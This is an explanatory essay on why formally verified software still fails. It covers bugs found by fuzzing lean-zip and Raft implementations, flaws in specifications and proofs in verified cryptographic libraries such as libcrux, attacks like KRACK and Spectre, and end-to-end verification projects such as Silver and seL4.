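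Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from the code before giving it to an AI agent, Claude, so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly altered inputs to see what makes it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. The agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

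It did find one in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using arithmetic that wraps around to zero at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever is next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed the size of a file inside it as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

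The second bug was in lean-zip's archive reader. The reader tried to allocate memory for the amount of data listed in a ZIP file without first checking how large the file really was, so a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The standard unzip program makes this check. None of lean-zip's theorems covered the archive reader. The missing check also allowed a ZIP file to trigger the error in the runtime.

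Gopinathan considers the absence of memory errors the more remarkable result. It is impressive, but it is partly due to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors even in programs without correctness theorems. A fuzzer that looks for crashes also doesn't check whether lean-zip decompresses a file correctly, which is what the theorem guarantees. To separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language, someone would have to run the same test on a compression library written in Lean without proofs.

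### When only the design is verified

Verdi's developers proved theorems about the code that their servers run. Most programmers who implement Raft, the protocol in Verdi, instead write the code by hand from a published design that has its own specification and proofs. Lim, Primi and Padhye (2026), writing for the testing company Antithesis, report bugs in every such implementation they tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

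Raft servers keep identical logs of commands and carry out the commands in order. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader adds new commands to the log and sends them to the other servers. Once a majority of servers has stored a command, the leader commits it, meaning that the servers can safely carry it out.

The test sent random commands to three servers, and each server computed a running fingerprint of the commands it had carried out. If two servers had different fingerprints after the same number of commands, they had diverged. Disturbing the network was enough to cause this. In one run, all three servers carried out the same first 243 commands, but the 244th command was different on one of them.

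Lim and colleagues traced three bugs in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools depend on. The most serious involves heartbeats, the short messages a leader sends to show that it is still active. Suppose server A leads term 5, and server B has just won the election for term 6, but A has not yet received any message about it. A client sends A command X, and while A is preparing the log entry, a heartbeat from B arrives and changes A's term number to 6. A then labels X with term 6 and sends it out, although B leads that term and may have put a different command, Y, in the same position. Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so some servers carry out X and others Y.

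The design rules this out because it treats each step on a server as indivisible. HashiCorp's code handles almost everything one step at a time, but it handles heartbeats separately, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections, so a heartbeat can arrive in the middle of another step.

The other two bugs leave servers stuck. If a planned handover of leadership is interrupted, the old leader may never clear the flag that marks the handover as in progress. If it later becomes leader again, it refuses all requests until somebody restarts it. The third bug affects a server that has fallen far behind and receives a complete copy of the current state. The Raft paper requires such a server to discard its old log if it conflicts with the copy, but HashiCorp's code keeps it. The server then rejects each new entry because it doesn't fit the old log, the leader sends the complete state again, and this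 repeats indefinitely. Raft's formal specification covers neither handovers nor copies of the complete state.

Antithesis makes the testing platform that found these bugs, so it has an interest in showing that proofs are not enough. But it explains each failure step by step and has published the test along with its bug report on HashiCorp Raft.

Specifications written for existing implementations can be wrong too. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of proof tasks, reports a false theorem in a specification of etcd's version of Raft. The theorem was meant to state that once a command is committed, the leader of every later term has it in its log, but its author used the term in which the command was created instead of the term in which it was committed. A command created in term 2 might not be committed until term 4, and the leader of term 3 might never have had it. This kind of error is fairly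 safe, because a sound proof checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem, and trying to prove it may reveal the mistake. A missing requirement like IronFleet's is harder to notice because the proof can still succeed.

Building the model from the code can narrow the gap between design and implementation. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write models of 48 existing systems, compare them with records of what the programs actually did, and search the models for violations. The agents found 249 bugs and reproduced every one in the real code. They also had to recognise when a departure from the textbook design was intentional. For example, MongoDB, a database whose replication follows Raft, can be set to report data as committed before it reaches permanent storage, which makes it faster. This is a bug under the usual Raft specification, but MongoDB's developers chose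 it. Such a search can miss bugs that a proof would rule out, since it covers only the situations in the model.

### Classifying the bugs

The table applies the repair rule to the 29 bugs that the four main studies describe individually, classifying each by whether its repair would require changing the theorem. It leaves out CompCert's crashes because the compiler's theorem covers only successful compilations.

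| Software | Implementation failures | Design failures | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| CompCert (2011) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HashiCorp Raft | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the implementation failures are straightforward. Engineers can repair IronFleet's tools, CompCert's front end, Lean's runtime, HashiCorp's handling of heartbeats, or the four pieces of shim code that gave wrong results without changing the theorem. The two false assumptions, both in Chapar, are that the network doesn't duplicate packets and that it doesn't lose them. When a packet was lost, clients kept reading old data.

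The design failures are more surprising. Four are faults in a specification: IronFleet's missing requirement, Chapar's useless check, and the two cases in which CompCert's description of the PowerPC lacked a limit. CompCert's users, like the makers of the pump, would count those two as implementation failures. The other eight are coding mistakes that no theorem ruled out. Five of them made Verdi's servers crash or stop responding. Verdi's theorem guarantees that its servers never give wrong answers. A crashed server gives no answers, so it satisfies the theorem, just as a pump that never starts satisfies a limit on the dose. The remaining three are the bug in lean-zip's archive reader and the two HashiCorp bugs that leave servers stuck.

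If bugs were classified by where the mistake is, those eight would also be implementation failures, making 23 implementation failures and 4 design failures instead of 15 and 12. Both counts are reasonable. A team can use the 23 and 4 to decide where to look for mistakes, and the 15 and 12 to see how many it could prevent by proving the theorems it already has. On either count, nobody found a proved function in IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, CompCert or lean-zip that violated its own theorem.

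The tally can't show which risk is greater in general, because the tests were much better at finding implementation failures. Csmith compares compilers with one another, so it can't detect a rule of C that all of them follow and that leads programmers into mistakes. A fuzzer detects crashes, and the Raft test checks a property that Raft's designers had already written down. Finding IronFleet's missing requirement required people who expected something the specification didn't mention. The software also has an unusually well-understood purpose. A C compiler follows a published standard, and a compression library must return the data it received, so their specifications are easier to get right than most.

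The studies also count bugs without measuring the harm they caused. CompCert's two PowerPC bugs did no harm because the assembler caught them, while one error in Lean's runtime affected every version of Lean 4.

As proofs cover more of the code, design failures should make up a larger share of the remaining bugs, even if their number stays the same. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an early sign of this. It describes AI agents building verified programs to check the output of other solvers, and identifies the specifications as the main remaining risk once the code, proofs and solvers have all been checked. Reviewers found defects in the specifications, including some that came from the published standards.

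## How have verified cryptographic libraries failed?

Cryptography is well suited to formal proof because its specifications are short, public and stable. Verified cryptographic libraries have still failed, mostly in places where nobody had written or run a proof, and sometimes because a correct theorem covered too few kinds of attack.

Cryptography is a favourable field for formal verification. The American standard FIPS 203, for example, defines ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers, as a series of numbered algorithms. Engineers can turn these into a mathematical specification almost line by line. Most cryptographic routines also have a fixed limit on how long they run, which lets tools automate much of the proof, according to *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024). A team from Galois and Amazon Web Services used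 this approach to verify production libraries without modifying the code.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that the code companies ship rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard. Programmers rearrange it for speed and for particular processors, and proofs can catch the mistakes this introduces. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one such mistake in a Rust version of SHA-3, a standard function that computes a fingerprint of some data. The code produced its output in eight-byte blocks. If a caller asked for output in instalments and one instalment ended partway through a block, the next call wrote the leftover bytes and then overwrote them with the following blocks. Callers that asked for all the output at once got the right answer, but ML-KEM and the signature standard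 ML-DSA ask for it in instalments. The AI agent working on the proof could not complete it for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines two Rust libraries from Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper). The first, libcrux, includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The second, hpke-rs, implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. The paper describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs.

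One of the nine bugs was in the message counter of hpke-rs. Each encrypted message needs a nonce, a number that a program must never use twice with the same key, and hpke-rs derived it from a 32-bit counter. After 4,294,967,296 messages, the counter returned to zero and the nonces repeated, which can let an eavesdropper read or forge messages. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* explains that the code checked for this, but compared the counter with a value larger than any 32-bit number. The bug was serious but hard to trigger, because few applications send four billion messages with one key.

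Another bug was easier to exploit. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and a verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066 because a programmer had doubled a constant. The signature format can't hold numbers above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) points out that a dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected. The GitLab Advisory Database's *libcrux-ml-dsa* page confirms that the check was faulty.

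Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which does cryptographic audits and maintains competitors to both of Cryspen's libraries. Symbolic Software's posts are openly hostile, but anyone can check their technical claims against the public code, and Cryspen has fixed several of the bugs.

### A byte-order bug in Signal

The bug that did the most visible damage affected the messaging app Signal. In October 2025, Signal announced a protocol that uses ML-KEM to regularly replace the keys in a conversation. In Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol*, a sender can compute the first part of an ML-KEM ciphertext before receiving the recipient's whole public key. Cryptographic libraries don't usually support this, so Cryspen added an incremental interface to libcrux at Signal's request (Bhargavan, 2025, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*).

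A copy of Signal's code, Docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, includes the functions for each step:

1. The recipient generates a key pair and sends a 64-byte header.
2. The sender uses the header to compute a shared secret and the first 960 bytes of the ciphertext, and saves 2,080 bytes of intermediate results.
3. When the other 1,152 bytes of the public key arrive, the sender reloads those results and computes the last 128 bytes of the ciphertext.
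4. The recipient uses both parts of the ciphertext to recover the shared secret.

Programs have to convert numbers to bytes and back, and they can put either byte of a two-byte number first. For example, 1,000 is 3 × 256 + 232, so a program can store it as 3, 232 or as 232, 3. A program that expects the opposite order reads it as 59,395. Libcrux has separate versions of its code, called backends, for different processors, and these did not handle byte order consistently. This kind of mismatch can leave the two people with different secrets, so neither can decrypt the other's messages. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, decryption failed for Signal users on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

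Signal's programmers attached conditions to these functions for the prover, but the conditions concern only lengths. For example, the saved results must be 2,080 bytes long, which they would be even if the two bytes in every pair were swapped. The file's one test runs both people's steps on a single computer, so it could also miss a disagreement between backends. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had described the ML-KEM code as formally verified for functional correctness. He introduced the new interface in the next paragraph without saying whether the proofs covered it.

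### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To keep ciphertexts short, the sender compresses each number to d bits, and the recipient expands it again. FIPS 203 defines the expansion of a compressed number y as 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so programmers add half the divisor before they divide:

decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

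The specification in libcrux instead had:

decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. Someone had evidently copied it from the compression function just above, where it belongs because that function divides by 3,329. With d = 4, the specification expanded 1 to 312 instead of 208. With d = 1, it expanded 0 to 832.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) lists five values of d and reports that the specification disagreed with FIPS 203 on every input for all of them. This is true for four of the values. With d = 11, both formulas expand 0 to 0 and differ on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

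The specification had contained the error since August 2024, but the Rust code had always used the correct formula. A proof was supposed to connect the code to the specification, but the build settings put that module on a list of modules whose proofs the checker accepts without checking. The project's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

Trying to complete the proofs would probably have exposed the wrong constant in the definition, because the code and the definition give different answers and a sound checker would have rejected the proof. Symbolic Software argues that even a complete set of proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but that could have happened only if the code had contained the same mistake. Cryspen's own *RWC 2025 Slides* (2025) advised, "Review specs, not code – but computer-check proofs!" Following either half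 of this advice for this module could have caught the error.

The other three errors in specifications and proofs were also slips:

- The specification of ML-KEM encryption added two polynomials in incompatible forms, because its author had left out the step that converts one of them back. This is like adding a sound's frequencies to its waveform.
- A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, would each fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped this proof because it was slow.
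- In the ML-DSA proofs, the definition of a processor's multiplication instruction computed x × x instead of x × y.

The multiplication error is the hardest to assess. The developers had hidden the incorrect definition from the automated solver and given it unproved rules that described x × y correctly. The definition contradicts those rules, and in principle anything can be proved from a contradiction. But the solver used only the rules, so the error may never have led it to accept faulty code.

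None of these four errors made the running software give a wrong answer. Cryspen's engineers would have to change the theorems to repair the faults in the specifications, so those faults are design failures under the repair rule. They were harmless as long as the code didn't follow them.

### Five types of failure, and Amazon's library

Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarises. Each has an example in Cryspen's libraries:

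- Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model in the proof. Libcrux's substitute for one ARM instruction gave wrong SHA-3 results on machines that lacked the instruction, so the same seed produced different keys on two computers.
- Code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error. One function crashed the whole program if a message failed to decrypt, although the verified routine beneath it had correctly returned an error.
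- A specification is consistent but lacks a rule that users need. With libcrux's version of the signature scheme ECDSA, anyone could turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message, which Bitcoin's rules forbid.
- Code that joins verified parts together contains a slip. While reading an ML-DSA signature, libcrux tested the previous row's count instead of the current one, and so never tested the last row.
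- The specification or proof is itself wrong, as with the decompression constant.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library but thought Amazon managed them better. Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library, reruns them automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which processors. These practices would have exposed the decompression constant, since the proof would have failed the first time it ran. They help less with code that nobody has tried to prove correct. The programme for ICMC's 2026 talk *Understanding Formal Verification* mentions a case in which the approach used to verify mlkem-native, an ML-KEM implementation that Amazon's library uses, fell short.

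### The developers' account

Cryspen replied on February 12, 2026, a week after Symbolic Software published its first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that verified libraries still have bugs, but that across several projects over a decade, the bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified components while large verified components stayed free of them.

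The main evidence comes from HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from it. Another 1,800 lines are unverified C stubs, some of them platform-specific, from the compiler that generates the C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the stubs, such as byte-order errors on platforms that the developers did not test.

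Bhargavan reports that most of the bugs were in the stubs, which are only about 1.3 percent as long as the generated code. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, although he gives no exact count and is describing his own project. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in distributed systems.

Bhargavan's account of libcrux has held up less well. He acknowledged two bugs, including his own mistake in the substitute for the ARM instruction, and said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied the same day, citing the decompression constant, the missing conversion and the false lemma. Whether these count as bugs "in the verified code" depends on whether the phrase includes specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's statement holds if the phrase means Rust code that violated a theorem someone had checked.

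The two sides also disagree about what is verified before a change is merged. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the repository must first pass verification of all the code. Symbolic Software searched the repository and reported that no automatic process ever enabled the proofs marked as slow, which included the false lemma. Bhargavan did say in his post that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

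Symbolic Software (2026) complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked it on GitHub, accused it of irresponsible disclosure, and later copied the fixes without credit. In March, Cryspen fixed the two faults in ML-DSA signature verification and credited the discoverer.

Later tests of libcrux's ML-KEM code have gone well. Symbolic Software (2026) built a test suite around the kinds of bug it had found in audits, and libcrux passed all 54 of the ML-KEM tests that could be run on it. bshastry (2026) compared several ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, over about 181 million calls and found no disagreements. But neither exercise checks the specifications or proofs, and neither would have caught the wrong decompression constant, because it never affected the running code.

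### From Rust to the proof language

Cryspen's engineers write libcrux's newer algorithms in Rust but prove theorems about a translation into F*. The tool hax produces this translation in 35 steps, none of them verified. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines whether the translation preserves the security properties that the proofs are supposed to establish, and identifies three kinds of gap. The translation can change what a program means, it can rely on operations that have almost no specification in F*, and it lets programmers assume facts without proving them.

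Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate the gaps. All five compile, pass ordinary tests and go through hax without a warning. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* explains them in detail.

One function prepares a secret key for the signature scheme Ed25519. It should clear the key's top bit but sets it instead, and the next line makes F* assume that the bit is clear. F* can derive any conclusion from this contradiction, so it accepts every later claim in the function. This is more a misuse of assumptions, which most proof tools allow, than a flaw in the translation. Reviewers can search for assumptions, but programmers do use them in practice. In the copy of Signal's code, they assume that the first encryption step succeeds and that the saved results have the right length.

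A second program exploits integer overflow. The F* version treats an overflow as an error that stops the program, as Rust does in test builds. In the builds that users run, the number silently wraps around, as the counter in hpke-rs did. The theorem still holds for input within the routine's limits, but input outside them can produce a wrong answer where the F* version would have stopped.

The third concerns ChaCha20, a cipher that repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 or 7 places. The library of definitions for F* doesn't define rotation, and Symbolic Software concludes that a version of the cipher with every rotation off by one place would also pass verification. This is true only if the specification doesn't mention the rotations. If it required a rotation by 16 places, F* would reject code that rotated by 15, because it couldn't prove the results equal.

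The last two programs contain loops that retry until they find an acceptable value, as ML-DSA does when it signs. Unless the programmer supplies a quantity that shrinks on each pass, hax inserts the constant 0, and F* then has to prove that 0 is less than 0, which is impossible. Both programs failed F*'s full check, for a reason Symbolic Software considers unrelated. They would therefore mislead only a team that skipped the check, but Symbolic Software reports that projects do skip it for modules with such loops.

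All five are demonstrations; Kobeissi did not find them in released software. Symbolic Software also grants that hax provides real verification for simple arithmetic and fixed-length loops, and confirmed that F* rejects code that breaks its stated guarantees. It told hax's maintainers about the loop problem before publishing and described the repair as a one-line change. Closing other gaps would require hax to translate a later stage of the Rust compiler's output, as the rival tool Aeneas does. Two months earlier, Bhargavan had listed hax among the components that Cryspen has to review and test because no proof covers them. Both sides therefore accept that the translator belongs to the trusted computing base, and Kobeissi adds evidence of how much can go wrong there without a warning.

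### Correct proofs and stronger attackers

A correct proof about the right code can still fail to guarantee security if the theorem assumes too weak an attacker. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that decrypting messages without the key is as hard as factoring a large number n, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by n and sends the remainder. The recipient, who knows the primes, can find the square roots of that remainder.

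Ron Rivest soon pointed out a weakness, as MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* recounts. An attacker who can persuade the recipient to decrypt a message of the attacker's choosing has a much easier task. Suppose n is 77:

1. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and keeps the remainder, 23.
2. The attacker asks the recipient to decrypt 23, which has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
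3. If the recipient returns 32, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 22. The largest common factor of 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes.

An answer of 45 reveals the other prime, 7. The answers 10 and 67 reveal nothing, so the attacker tries again with a new number. Each attempt succeeds about half the time. The attack follows from Rabin's proof, which shows that anyone able to decrypt messages can factor n. The theorem covers attackers who have to decrypt on their own, but here the recipient decrypts for them. Cryptographers now usually demand security against attackers who can obtain decryptions of other messages, which requires a different theorem.

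A device that joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that does not violate either property. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key and starts numbering its packets, using the numbers as nonces. If the access point gets no reply, it resends the third message. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the device reinstall the key and restart its numbering. The device then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, and an attacker who knows what one packet contains can often work out the contents of another with the same nonce.

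The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem remained true. The proofs did not model when or how often a device installs a key. Manufacturers fixed the problem by stopping devices from reinstalling a key already in use, but a proof could rule out the attack only if its theorem covered key installation.

Computer-checked proofs carry this danger too. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) examined an implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol that its developers had verified with EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. Such a protocol should let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret evidence for it. The proof that nobody could pass off a false statement as true was wrong, and an attacker could make honest users accept one. The formal definition of zero knowledge was also too weak, so the person checking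 the statement could recover the secret. Repairing the faulty proof would not have protected the secret without a stronger definition.

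## Can implementation risk be removed by proving every layer?

End-to-end verification, which proves every layer of a system together, can remove much of the implementation risk that earlier verified software left open. A single theorem covers the application, the compiler that translates it, the processor that runs it and the description of the processor's circuit. People still have to trust the specification at the top, the model of the hardware at the bottom, and the proof checker. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 exploited processor behaviour that such hardware models usually leave out. In 2026, people using AI models found a series of soundness bugs in proof assistants.

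### From a word counter to a circuit

Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, took a program that counts the words in a text and proved that a circuit runs it correctly. The circuit is Silver, a simple processor that they designed themselves. The proof has four parts:

1. The specification is a mathematical function that gives the number of words in a text. The researchers produced a program in the language CakeML and proved that it meets this specification.
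2. CakeML's verified compiler translated the program into machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out.
3. The researchers proved that their code for reading input and writing output behaves as the compiler's theorem assumes.
4. They proved that the circuit follows Silver's instruction set, which lists the instructions the processor accepts and what each one does.

Each part shows that a lower level does only what the level above it allows. Let B(x) be the set of things that can happen at level x, and let S be the set that the specification accepts. Leaving aside programs that run out of memory, the proofs establish:

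B(circuit) ⊆ B(machine code) ⊆ B(CakeML program) ⊆ S

Therefore, B(circuit) ⊆ S. The proof uses the definitions of CakeML and the instruction set, but neither appears in its conclusion.

In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes two ways to guarantee that a translation step is correct. A certified compiler has one proof that covers every program it compiles, while a certifying compiler produces a new proof with each program. Silver's developers used both. CakeML's compiler has one general proof, and the tool that writes out the circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware description language, produces a new proof each time it runs.

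The final theorem assumes that the text is no longer than about 5 megabytes, that someone has loaded the program into memory correctly, and that the memory and other devices behave as the model describes. Under these conditions, the circuit eventually stops after printing the correct count or, if it runs out of memory, the beginning of it. For example, if the correct count is 12, the theorem allows the machine to stop after printing 1, as long as it does not report success.

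Joining the proofs exposed a mistake in the compiler's existing theorem. Its assumption about the machine's starting state included contradictory conditions on where data sits in memory, so no machine could satisfy it and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody noticed it until the researchers tried to prove that a particular machine met the assumption.

Running the programs exposed another mistake. The first ones the researchers loaded onto Silver failed their start-up checks because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The compiler's theorem permitted this because it allowed programs to stop early for lack of memory, and the developers had treated a failed start-up check as a lack of memory. They have since changed the start-up code so that it falls back on a working configuration.

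Earlier projects had connected fewer layers. A project from the late 1980s included a verified processor and two verified compilers, but the compilers could not run on the processor, and one of the project's architects called the languages they compiled too simple for practical use. Verisoft, in the 2000s, had a more sophisticated processor than Silver but relied on an unproved tool to turn the processor's design into Verilog. Silver can run CakeML's own compiler, but compiling a one-line program takes about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

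### Why an auditor can skip the middle specifications

In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala (2026) argues that adding layers to a proof can make specification errors less dangerous, because a proof covering all the layers catches every disagreement between them that matters to the final theorem. Each layer does add another specification that could be wrong, and the definition of a programming language can fill a book, while the specification of an important program might fit on a page. Chlipala uses undefined behaviour in C to illustrate the danger of proving layers separately.

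Suppose a C program for an infusion pump stores 100 dose settings. If it tries to read a 101st, the rules of C allow anything to happen, which programmers call undefined behaviour. Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. Suppose the program reads setting number i and then stops the motor if i is greater than 100. The compiler can delete this check as unnecessary, because reading the setting is only defined if i is at most 100.

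Suppose two teams prove their layers separately. The application's developers use a definition of C in which reading past the end of a list returns zero. Their program is safe under that definition because it reads a harmless zero and then stops the motor. The compiler's developers use a definition in which the same read is undefined, so deleting the check is correct. Both proofs are valid, but the pump runs without the check because the proofs rely on different definitions of C.

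If the teams have to combine their theorems, the proof fails because the compiler's theorem applies only to programs that never read past the end of a list, and the application's developers cannot prove that theirs never does. If the compiler's developers instead promise that such a read returns zero, they cannot prove that the compiler does this. Somebody has to change the program, the compiler or the definition of C before the final theorem can be proved.

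Errors in the middle specifications can survive only if they make no difference to that theorem. If the description of the pump's instruction set swaps the codes for addition and subtraction, but the compiler and the processor both follow it, the pump still delivers the right doses. The description is part of a lemma, a statement proved as a step towards the theorem, so an auditor who wants to know what the pump does doesn't need to read it. The error would matter to a customer who bought the processor and used another company's compiler, but that would be a different system with a different theorem.

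The bugs in earlier verified software partly support Chlipala's argument. CompCert's developers would have discovered the limit missing from their description of the PowerPC if they had tried to connect that description to a verified processor. Proving every layer would also have covered the unproved code that connected Verdi to its operating system, though ruling out the crashes would have required a theorem that the servers keep answering. IronFleet's top specification omitted the requirement that a repeated request take effect only once, as users expected, and proving more layers underneath could not have revealed that omission.

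The argument also requires adjacent proofs to use the same definitions, which is much easier to ensure in a single proof assistant. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof that an open-source industrial processor follows the official specification of its instruction set. The proof covers each type of instruction, including illegal ones, and shows that it changes the processor's state exactly as the specification requires. The processor is much more realistic than Silver, but the proof relies on commercial verification tools, so software developers can't simply add it to a proof in Rocq. Until someone connects the hardware and software proofs, people still have to trust the instruction-set specification.

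### A lightbulb and a garage door

Chlipala and his colleagues have built two small systems to show that the method works. The first controls a lightbulb over a network. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) represented the controller's application, device drivers, compiler and processor in Rocq as one mathematical object and proved that the whole system works correctly. They point out that earlier projects had made the task easier with invented instruction sets and unrealistic input and output. Silver, for example, has its own instruction set, and all the input to its programs is already in memory when they start. The lightbulb controller uses RISC-V, an established instruction set, and receives its commands through an Ethernet card.

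In a talk on the project, *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (2020), Chlipala and colleagues explain that they first built the controller from a commercial RISC-V chip and C code compiled with GCC. They then made verified replacements for the hardware and the software and showed that each worked with the original version of the other. Running the verified software on a commercial chip tests whether the formal description of RISC-V matches the chips manufacturers sell, which no proof inside Rocq can establish.

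The second system opens and closes a garage door, made of Lego in the demonstration, for the owner of a secret cryptographic key. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues verified all the software installed on the device, but not its processor. They proved some parts as mathematical functions and others as C-like programs or machine code, and then combined the results in Rocq. Erbsen and colleagues say that people can audit the main theorem without understanding the internal interfaces or trusting the tools, because it refers only to machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. The theorem also guarantees a limit on the software's memory use, and a guarantee of that kind would have ruled out the stack overflow in Verdi.

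An auditor still has to decide whether the theorem describes how people want a garage door to behave. The software flips one bit when it receives an authenticated message. The fact that the bit opens the door is domain knowledge, like the direction of the hospital's urgency scale. The theorem still holds if a thief opens the door with the owner's stolen key, or if the door jams.

Both systems are demonstrations, but end-to-end proofs have reached production software where the specification is purely mathematical. Fiat Cryptography, another project that Chlipala worked on, generates arithmetic code for encryption, and all the major web browsers use this code. Its first versions relied on ordinary C compilers and produced slower code than experts could write by hand. A companion tool, CryptOpt, now makes small random changes to the assembly code, such as reordering instructions, and keeps the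 fastest version. A verified checker confirms that it computes the same function as the original. According to *Formal Verification: The Ultimate Fitness Function*, one proof in Rocq covers everything from the mathematics to the assembly code, so nobody has to trust the random search or a C compiler.

### What lies below the proof

Lööw and colleagues list what they still trust beneath the Silver circuit. They trust the commercial software that converts the Verilog into settings for an FPGA, a chip that users can configure to act as many different circuits. They also trust the chip, its memory and the code that connects Silver to them. In the laboratory, a Python script on a separate ARM processor running Linux loaded the program and displayed its output. The researchers chose this arrangement for convenience and could replace it with something simpler. Even so, the Silver system is a clear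 improvement on earlier CakeML programs, whose users had to trust an entire operating system and the formal models of ARM and x86 processors.

The proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel stop at a higher layer. They run from a high-level specification to binary code, and they rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common kinds of error. Satisfying the proofs' assumptions can take users a lot of work. For example, a device that writes directly to memory, such as a network card, could overwrite the kernel's data even if the kernel's code is correct. seL4's developers therefore require users to verify the device's driver or put a verified component around it that checks each access.

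According to an older version of seL4's documentation, the low-level code that the proofs leave out may contain faults. This includes the code that manages the processor's caches and address translation. The developers had reviewed this code by hand. They attributed the gaps in the proofs to the limited resources of a research project and thought that further proofs could, in theory, close all of them, because other groups had already verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. That seems right for code, which people can describe completely, but it is less convincing for the physical processor, because a proof about hardware still needs a model of it.

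seL4's developers know that one of their assumptions about this model is false. Their confidentiality proof shows that secrets do not leak from one program to another, assuming that the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers state plainly that it doesn't. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs, the confidentiality theorem covers storage channels inside the kernel, such as a value that one program causes the kernel to store and another program can read. It does not cover timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes.

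### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers published Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018. Both attacks use timing to read data that should be inaccessible. They work because modern processors do not wait for every slow step to finish. A processor predicts the outcome, carries on, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

Suppose a program checks that i is no greater than 100 before it reads item i of a list. In one form of Spectre, the attacker supplies valid values of i until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supplies a much larger value. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret from beyond the end of the list and uses it to choose which other piece of memory to load. When the check fails, the processor discards these results, but the piece of memory it loaded stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker times memory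 reads to find which piece is now quick to read, and works out the secret from that. Meltdown left a similar trace in the cache. It could read the operating system's memory because the affected processors let later instructions use data before enforcing the rule against reading it.

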